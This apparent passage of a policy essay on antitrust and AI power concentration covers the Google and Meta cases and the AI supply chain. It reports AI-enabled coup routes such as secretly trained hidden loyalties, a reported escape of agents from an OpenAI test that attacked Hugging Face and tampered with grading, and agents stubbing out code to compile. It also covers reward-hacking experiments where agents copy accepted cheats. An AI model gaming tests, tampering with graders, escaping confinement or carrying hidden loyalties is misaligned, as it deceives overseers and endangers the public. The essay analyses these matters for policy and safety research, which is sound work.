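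The government wanted Google to sell the exchange, warning that Google could otherwise manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*. Google answered that the exchange's technology handles 55 million requests a second and had to keep working. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale, calling it "neither realistic nor needed". Under an earlier ruling against Microsoft, the government had to show a significant causal connection between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly. She thought lawful advantages, such as the number of advertisers using Google's bidding tool, explained too much of its position.

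She ordered Google to let publishers use the ad server without the exchange, and to connect both to competitors' systems. Google must also explain in writing how its ad server chooses advertisements, and provide a record for each one of the competing prices, any adjustments and why the winner was chosen. A monitor will have access to Google's source code for six years; the government had asked for fifteen.

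Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, criticises the judge for treating a break-up as too complex and too much work for Google. Montoya also argues that the judge gave little weight to evidence that Google had found a new way to favour itself whenever it dropped an old one. That evidence matters because conduct rules can only forbid tricks that somebody has thought of, while a separately owned exchange would have no reason to favour Google's ad server.

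Complexity therefore made Google's auctions hard for the government to supervise and to separate. Google had built much of this business by buying other companies, but in 2018 it combined the ad server and the exchange into one product. The electricity holding companies were easier to split because their local companies had stayed separate.

The records Brinkema ordered are an unusually direct remedy for ignorance, because a publisher who suspects that Google sold its space too cheaply will be able to look up the bids. The monitor has a harder job, since 55 million requests a second is nearly 5 trillion a day. The monitor will have to test samples and use software to spot odd patterns, much as the Defense Department's auditors do. Neither publishers nor the monitor can start yet. In October, Google and the government still disagreed about who should nominate the monitor and whether Google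 should have six or twelve months to connect its exchange to competitors, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The order takes effect 60 days after Brinkema signs it, and Google has said it will appeal.

### Meta: a giant with competitors

The FTC sued Facebook in 2020 over its purchases of the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had reviewed both deals at the time and allowed them. It now argued that Facebook had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family.

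In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He found that looking at friends' posts took up only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent most of their time on the apps watching videos, many by strangers, which they could also do on TikTok or YouTube. With TikTok and YouTube counted, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time people spent in the market. Boasberg cited Hand's remark in *Alcoa* that 33 per cent was certainly not enough for a monopoly. Leaving YouTube out raised Meta's share to 54 per cent, which he still thought too low.

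The evidence that people switch between these apps was good, because some of it came from events that Meta did not control. When India banned TikTok in 2020, people there spent much more time on Facebook and Instagram. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, the same two apps gained more of its users' time than any others. This doesn't prove that YouTube can replace Facebook for people who want to see family photos. But Meta can't easily mistreat those people without also annoying the ones who come for videos, unless it can tell the two groups apart. The FTC argued that Meta could tell them apart and treated them differently by varying the number of advertisements it showed them, but Boasberg was not persuaded.

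The law the FTC relied on lets it stop only present or imminent violations, so Boasberg asked whether Meta had a monopoly in 2025. He never decided whether buying Instagram had harmed competition in 2012. If Meta once had a monopoly and lost it when TikTok arrived, the suit came too late. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) notes that the agency could have challenged the purchases under the Clayton Act, where it would not have had to prove a monopoly. The FTC has appealed, and the appeals court will hear this case and the Google search case in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

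Like US Steel, Meta lost share without getting smaller, although Brandeis had expected competition to shrink giant companies. TikTok took some of Meta's share, but Meta's advertising revenue still reached $161 billion in 2024. Its main competitors belonged to other giants, since Google owns YouTube and the Chinese company ByteDance created TikTok.

### What an antitrust suit cannot reach

The government has now failed in all three of its attempts to break up a large technology company, as Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out, and the Amazon and Apple trials are still to come. Even a victory over Meta would have done little about the problem Zarashaw described. Boasberg had to decide only which market Meta competes in and whether it has a monopoly there. A company with 30 per cent of its market can comply with the Sherman Act even if its own engineers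 cannot understand how it works. If Boasberg had ordered Meta to sell Instagram, each company could have ended up with its own copy of the same untraceable data.

The consumer welfare standard could in principle take some account of this, because poor privacy makes a product worse. But competition is unlikely to punish a company that loses track of personal data, because users cannot see what happens to their data inside Facebook or TikTok and so cannot choose the more careful company.

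The concept of market power also leaves out some advantages of absolute size. Edwards (1955), in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power*, argued that a very large company can outspend a small one even in a market where it has only a small share. Suppose a company that earns $10 billion a year starts a price war with a local firm worth $2 million, and each loses $3 million. The loss bankrupts the local firm but equals only about three hours of the larger company's earnings. Edwards thought very large companies treated each other more gently because they met in many markets and each could retaliate in all of them. He admitted he could not measure how common any of this was, which is one reason courts have found market share easier to use.

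Privacy law deals with Facebook's data more directly than antitrust law, since a regulator does not have to prove a monopoly to enforce it. European regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue for misusing personal data, and Meta's 2020 privacy settlement with the FTC was for $5 billion. Whoever oversees that settlement will need Meta's engineers to find out where the data went, and Meta disputes the FTC's authority over it. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that only the court has that authority, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

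## AI companies and the concentration of power

Google, which lost two monopoly cases over search and advertising, is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. The others include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Some critics make the usual antitrust complaint that a few firms can overcharge customers and shut out competitors. Others fear that whoever controls the most capable AI could seize a government without needing many people's help. The proposed remedies are much the same as in 1912, when Wilson wanted to restore competition and Roosevelt wanted to supervise the largest companies.

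### Chips, data centres and models

Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing (computers that companies rent in large data centres), models and applications. In 2023, for example, the application ChatGPT used OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese company TSMC.

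The layers that customers never see are the most concentrated. In Narechania and Sitaraman's figures, from about 2023, Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. Only TSMC and Samsung could manufacture these chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML sold the machines for making the smallest ones, at up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

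Several companies sell AI models, but the leaders may be getting further ahead. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier AI and that the others will struggle to catch up. Wilcox (2026) reports in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* that investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026.

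Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit this lead. The best of them were only months behind the leading closed models in late 2026, so a company that overcharges for last year's abilities will lose customers to them. But Narechania and Sitaraman point out that open models don't reduce concentration in the lower layers. Someone who downloads a large model for free still has to rent the chips to run it.

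### Whether developers really compete

In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, called competition among AI developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost weekly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He would not say whether four or five leading developers were enough for competition, but he thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. He worried more about chips, energy and construction, where a monopolist could squeeze the developers or a company could buy control of a chokepoint.

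Narechania and Sitaraman share that worry and go further, calling for rules that apply before any harm occurs. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year and spends $60 million renting computers from a cloud company that also sells its own model. If the cloud company raises the rent by a quarter, the developer pays an extra $15 million to a competitor. The developer could sue, but the Google search case shows how long that takes. Rules set in advance might require the cloud company to serve all developers on equal terms or stop selling models. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose publicly owned computing and user-owned cooperatives.

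Frequent releases are good evidence that existing developers compete for customers, but weaker evidence that a new one could join them. Building next year's best model can become more expensive even as matching last year's becomes cheaper. Ferguson's case would be stronger if new developers were reaching the frontier without backing from a large cloud or chip company. The structure of the industry shows that cloud companies could charge rival developers more or serve them worse, but Narechania and Sitaraman's case would be stronger with evidence that they do.

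Competition among AI companies today may also depend on investors' money. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals.

### How AI could make a coup easier

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much more serious problem than high prices. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute for AI Strategy, about the report.

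Nobody can rule alone. A ruler needs soldiers, police, officials and people to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow but failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

The next step is that AI may learn to do these people's jobs. If AI systems can plan operations, watch the population and control armed drones as well as people can, a ruler who has enough of them no longer needs to persuade anyone. The systems will still obey somebody, and the report describes three ways in which a small group could gain from this:

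- A head of state could openly order that military AI systems follow him personally, and replace officers who might have refused.
- Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him while it behaves normally in tests. The armed forces might then buy it, and if it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning. This becomes more likely if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow into a large one.

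The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is to stay secret. Suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of warning the authorities, whatever the others do. A plot of 1,000 people then has about one chance in 23,000 of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true figures would be less extreme, but the smaller plot would still be much more likely to stay secret.

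Each of these dangers is worse when only a few companies develop AI. If every ministry and regiment uses the same company's model, a hidden loyalty in that model affects all of them.

### Objections to the coup argument

Small groups have often staged coups without AI. A few units in the capital may be enough if the rest of the army stands aside, so people's power to refuse to take part was never as strong a check as the argument suggests. AI is therefore less of a break with the past in countries with weak institutions than in established democracies, where plotters would normally expect far more resistance.

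The second and third routes also depend on nobody else having similar AI. A government or rival company with a slightly less capable model could use it to detect the plot or defend against it. This objection is strong as long as open models remain only months behind the leading ones. It would weaken if one developer's systems began improving themselves much faster than everyone else's.

AI systems might also refuse to take part. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train them to do so, which could work better than relying on soldiers, since every copy of a well-trained model would refuse. But if somebody secretly retrained the model, every copy would comply, and control once spread among thousands of soldiers would rest with the few people who can change the training. The report therefore also recommends independent audits for hidden loyalties, strong security against tampering,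 and giving several groups access to the most capable systems.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. If he put it in charge of an army and it had aims of its own, it might not hand the power back. This risk could deter a careful plotter, but it adds to the danger if a careless one goes ahead.

Nobody has yet staged such a coup, so the argument is a forecast, but parts of it can be tested. One team could hide a loyalty in a model and have independent auditors look for it. If the auditors reliably find it, a coup through hidden loyalties becomes much less worrying. If they usually miss it, governments have a good reason not to put a single company's model in charge of weapons.

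### Breaking up the developers or watching them

The argument about coups partly supports Wilson's side of the old debate. With ten developers of similar strength, no chief executive would have a system that the others couldn't match. But competition can make developers careless, because each fears that another will release a better model first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

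More developers would also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each had a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous accident in a year, five together would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one, and twenty a 33 per cent chance. The real risks are unknown and would differ between companies, but adding developers lowers the total risk only if it makes each of them much safer.

Breaking up an AI company would also be unusual because a model can be copied. When the government dissolved Standard Oil, each refinery could go to only one successor company. If it split OpenAI into three, each part could take a complete copy of the same model. Customers would immediately have three competing suppliers, but if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, three companies would have to guard it instead of one. Those who want to break up the industry therefore need to show how they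 would keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

Five AI developers are easier to supervise than fifty, but they are also easier for a government to control, as events in June 2026 showed. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic by the end of the month but kept the right to reconsider.

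People who worry about reckless companies might welcome this power, but it could also help a president stay in office illegally, because he would need to control only a few companies. Roosevelt's answer to such fears was that voters would hold the supervisors responsible, but that doesn't help if the supervisors are trying to avoid being voted out.

### Asking for permission to slow down

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their ability to exploit software flaws. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they worked.

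Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace of development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cited the July incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
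2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

The second step could violate the Sherman Act, because an agreement between competitors to develop products more slowly looks like an agreement to restrict output. Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*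 (2026). But OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

Ferguson was hostile, saying "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He thought regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption excused the existing ones from competing. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that when the state imposes a costly rule on everyone, the company that already follows it gains an advantage. If outside evaluation costs $50 million a year, for example, Anthropic can easily pay, but a start-up with a budget of $40 million cannot.

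Critics can cite Amodei's own essay, in which he wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Elbert Gary's dinners offered steelmakers much the same thing, since each could keep its prices up without losing business to the others. But a rule can be good even if it profits the companies that ask for it. If AI agents really could take over the internet, the public would gain from a slowdown even if Anthropic's shareholders gained too. A better test is whether the rule spares small developers whose systems pose little danger, and whether the companies use the extra time for safety work that outsiders can check.

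### What the law already allows

Whether developers need an antitrust exemption depends on what they want to discuss. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents escaped so that Anthropic can close the same gap, it is sharing the kind of technical warning that the FTC and the Justice Department accepted in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. An agreement not to train larger models before June, however, would make their customers wait longer for a better product. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover agreements on pace or release dates.

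Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under Biden, also thought existing law was enough. So did Stanley Woodward, who now heads the Justice Department's antitrust division and offered to meet with any developer who had a concern. But in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

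The developers have some reason to be nervous. A lawsuit in September claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company had already made an illegal agreement to slow down, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim may fail, but private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages even if the Justice Department sent a friendly letter, and only Congress could stop them.

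Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much smaller antitrust exemption. It would let companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal their data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to attach it to the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would help developers warn one another but would not let them agree to slow down.

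To justify more than this, the companies would need to name a useful agreement that the law now forbids and explain why they should make it themselves. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another way to organise safety talks. Congress could also set a speed limit by law, which would need no agreement between competitors. It did something similar in 1935 when, after the trouble with the petroleum code, it directly banned hot oil. Amodei has since moved in this direction. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

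### Supervision without a supervisor

So far the companies mostly supervise themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that executives of six companies, including Nvidia, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump said AI companies should police themselves. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. If someone sues over those meetings, the companies may cite the president's signature, as US Steel cited Roosevelt's approval of an acquisition it made in 1907.

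The plan resembles the layers of checks inside a large bank, but government examiners also inspect banks. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Accenture may do the work honestly, but with that much money at stake, it has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would legally require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for each day they failed to comply. At the maximum rate, a full year of fines would come to about 0.02 per cent of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Supporters of supervision would need to show that evaluators can find problems the companies missed, report them without permission and stop a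 release. They would also need to explain who could overrule the government if it misused its access.

### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which goes much further than Wilson or Roosevelt did. It would outlaw any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The "death sentence" of 1935 was milder, since it split up the electricity groups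 but left their power stations running.

The bill limits what an AI system can do, whatever the size of its developer. A start-up with ten employees could break the law, while a large company could keep growing if it built only weaker systems. The bill addresses the fear of coups more directly than breaking up large AI companies would. But a president planning a coup would turn to the armed forces first, so the bill would do little good if they could ignore it.

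The definition is also very broad. Some models already on sale arguably match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, so officials would have to decide which ones to destroy. Amodei objects that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. The bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy, but its supporters have to show that inspectors could detect a secret project in another country. Opponents need to show that developers can keep control of their systems while racing one another, and last summer's incidents make that difficult.

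Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance of passing a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats then won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new majority has promised to investigate AI companies but has not decided how. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

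## Whether AI removes the human limit on the size of institutions

A person can attend to only so much in a day, which limits both the executives who run AI companies and the committees that hope to supervise them. Brandeis expected this limit to keep companies small, and Hsu thought it made some banks too big to manage. AI may loosen the limit by reading the reports and making the routine decisions that a chief executive has no time for. But that would not guarantee that anyone understood the institution, or that it still had to consider what other people wanted.

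### When head office knows what the café manager knows

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig built a model of when a business does better under central control. In one of their examples, a chain of cafés, either each manager owns her shop and ovens or head office owns them all. A manager who owns her café has a good reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, because she could still earn money from that knowledge if she fell out with the chain. If head office owns the ovens, she makes less effort to learn, because her knowledge is worth nothing without them. Head office gains little from owning the ovens, because it can't use them well without her knowledge. The chain therefore produces more if the managers own the cafés.

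This is Hayek's argument about local knowledge, applied to ownership. It fails if head office can acquire the manager's knowledge. With detailed sales records and a good AI model, head office may be able to learn which customers like peppermint ice cream. It can then combine that knowledge with the advantages of running the cafés together, as long as it can keep track of them all.

Suppose there are N cafés and head office can follow only K of them. Let λ be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office runs her café together with others. Let a be the fraction of its value that her effort keeps if she works without head office. If the cafés are alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when:

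λ > (N/K) × (1 + a × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés, an a of 0.1 and a head office that can follow only 50 of them, λ must be more than 2.2 to justify central control. If AI lets head office follow all 100, a λ of just over 1.1 is enough. Central control can then be justified by a benefit from coordination that was previously too small. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no measured value of λ, so the formula shows that AI strengthens the case for central control, but not by how much.

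Most of their evidence comes from retailing before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. The market share of the four largest American retailers grew from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent.

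Computers were probably only one cause of that growth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invested heavily in information technology grew mainly in sales and much less in staff. This fits Canback's view that the real limit was on the number of employees. AI could matter more than earlier software because it can do employees' work as well as help supervise them.

Some decisions may stay local anyway. A waiter can see that a customer is annoyed before anyone records it. Rare events leave too little data for a model to learn from, and a signal can take about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to act without waiting for instructions. The law may also require a human judge or forbid a company to pool personal data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to shrink as AI improves. Legal obstacles could last longer because they don't depend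 on AI's limitations, but the largest companies will have the money and a reason to lobby against them.

AI can also bring knowledge to people outside large institutions. A café owner who can get good advice on purchasing and accounts from an AI model has less need to belong to a chain. Coase noticed that the telephone, too, could make firms either larger or smaller. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think central control will still work better where decisions depend heavily on one another. That suggests AI will do more to enlarge railways and electricity networks than chains whose main advantage was expertise.

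### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

In one well-documented case from software, a single person directed far more work than before. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner ran as many as 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time and finished in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. If so, he did roughly a hundred times as much work per day as each of them would have.

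Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a reason to praise Claude. But the new version works. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found signs that it was running on the rewritten version.

Sumner could not check a million new lines himself, so he supervised the process that produced them. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. He read samples of the old and new code side by side.

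He tried this on three files before starting on all 1,448, but about two minutes into the full run, the copies began interfering with one another's unsaved work. Later, when he told them to get the program to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty ones. Bun's existing tests, which contained more than a million checks, exposed many errors. Another 19 known faults got through and had to be fixed afterwards.

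Graicunas would have allowed Sumner four or five subordinates, but he exempted routine work, and much of the rewrite was routine. Sumner also had the old program to show him exactly what the new one should do. The president of the New Haven Railroad had no such guide when he bought a steamship line. The rewrite is therefore strong evidence that AI raises the limit for repetitive work with a clear right answer, but weaker evidence about the varied decisions that overloaded the New Haven's managers and the NRA's officials.

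### Control without understanding

Sumner still understood Bun after the rewrite because he had written the original and the new code followed it closely. An executive who gives AI a job she has never done will not have this advantage.

Suppose the chief executive of an insurance company tells its AI system to cut the cost of claims by 5 per cent, and it does. The system has learned that some customers give up when asked for the same form twice, so it now asks twice. In Williamson's model, this company has almost no control loss, because the chief executive got what she ordered. But neither she nor anyone else knows how the system did it, whereas hundreds of people would have known if clerks had done the same thing.

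AI could also help people understand an institution. AI agents could read the code of the 55 or so Facebook systems that Zarashaw could not account for and draw the diagram that the court's expert wanted. But someone has to ask them to do it, and a company facing a lawsuit may prefer not to know how its systems work.

The insurance example assumes that AI agents follow instructions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether they keep doing so when they work in groups. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent had to complete a programming task whose test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the test, and to report the problem if they could not finish the task as written. Vaid counted agents that tailored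 their code anyway as cheating.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, in which any code that passed the tests was labelled as accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

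Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share at that point was only 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others.

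Williamson assumed that each level of a firm loses a fairly steady share of the leader's intentions. In Vaid's teams, an entry in a shared file could cut the share of agents that obeyed the rule from 96 per cent to 6 per cent. Human employees copy each other's bad habits too, but they differ in temperament, while thousands of copies of one model are likely to react to the same entry in much the same way. A company that tested its agents one at a time could think it had them under control and then suddenly lose it.

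It is less clear how long the effect lasts. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had started with an empty record. But the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and no agent in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used a single kind of task and relied mainly on one OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test all 84 times. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a company can't avoid the problem just by choosing the right supplier.

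### Are corporations already artificial agents?

Some people think society already has long experience of powerful artificial agents. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argued that corporations fit the textbook definition of an intelligent agent because they take in information and act to achieve goals. A large corporation is also distinct from even its most powerful members. Apple, for example, could fire its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers, a computer scientist, considered the danger from intelligent robots very small but took the power of corporations seriously. A corporation can outlive everyone in it, and it cannot feel shame or guilt, so social pressure restrains it less than it restrains most people.

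The comparison helps explain why a company can pursue a goal that few of its members would choose for themselves. At AT&T, the combined work of people in fairly ordinary jobs kept the same management in office for decades.

But Kuipers compared the members of a corporation to the cells of a body, and employees, unlike cells, can read the company's plans, show them to a newspaper or resign. Employees of the Pennsylvania Railroad forced it to make its insurance scheme voluntary. Privacy engineers at Facebook wrote down what was wrong with its systems, and the document reached the press. Huamani reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company and its competitors were developing AI irresponsibly. Two colleagues who stayed publicly backed some of what he said, according to Fortune (2026). One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that Anthropic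 did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI. Even the firing of Jobs can be explained as the result of a quarrel among managers, without a corporate mind, as Kuipers acknowledged.

This check on companies is real but not very strong. Anthropic kept developing its models after Coxon left, and people at the New Haven burned its books instead of exposing them.

AI agents can object too. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, 14 per cent cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24 per cent behaved like whistleblowers. tbreak reports that they checked the false proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints, but had no tools to stop the cheats. In real incidents, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds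 no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop a group of misbehaving agents, although the agents who knew about the misbehaviour may have been those already inclined to join in.

A company has more influence over the consciences of its AI agents than over those of its employees. Employees learn right and wrong from their families, schools and churches before they are hired, whereas whoever trains an AI agent decides what it will object to and whom it will tell. If AI replaces most employees, Kuipers's comparison will describe companies better than it did in 2012. He noted that most of a corporation's knowledge was in its members' minds. This gives members some power over the corporation, because they take their knowledge with them when they leave. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to move much of that knowledge into systems the company owns.

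### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to the economy, the state and culture. It hypothesises that people will gradually lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces human labour and judgement. Unlike an AI-enabled coup, this would not require anyone to plan it.

The argument starts with two reasons why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. A government needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and officials to apply its laws, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. Companies need employees and customers, and most customers pay with money they earned by working. About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may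 do more than elections to keep governments responsive, but is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

Competition then encourages institutions to replace people, even if nobody wants people to lose influence. If AI makes better and faster investment decisions, a company that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Countries have a similar reason to automate their armies and civil services.

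Institutions have less reason to please people when they need them less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil money and depend less on taxing their citizens. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on wages. If a tenth of the country's workers strike for a year, it loses $8 billion, or 8 per cent of its revenue. Then AI takes over most of the work, and the government collects $200 billion, with only $10 billion from taxes on wages. It would now lose $1 billion from the same strike, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue, while the owner of a few large data centres could do far more damage by moving abroad.

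One institution might not be able to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, this would prevent poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also spend part of their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in anything. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

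Norway gives some reason for doubt, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Elections can evidently survive a large state income that doesn't come from wages. But Norway still needs most of its citizens to work. Pensioners are a better counterexample, because they do little paid work but few elected governments dare to cut their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' children still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Neither case shows what would happen if almost nobody's labour mattered.

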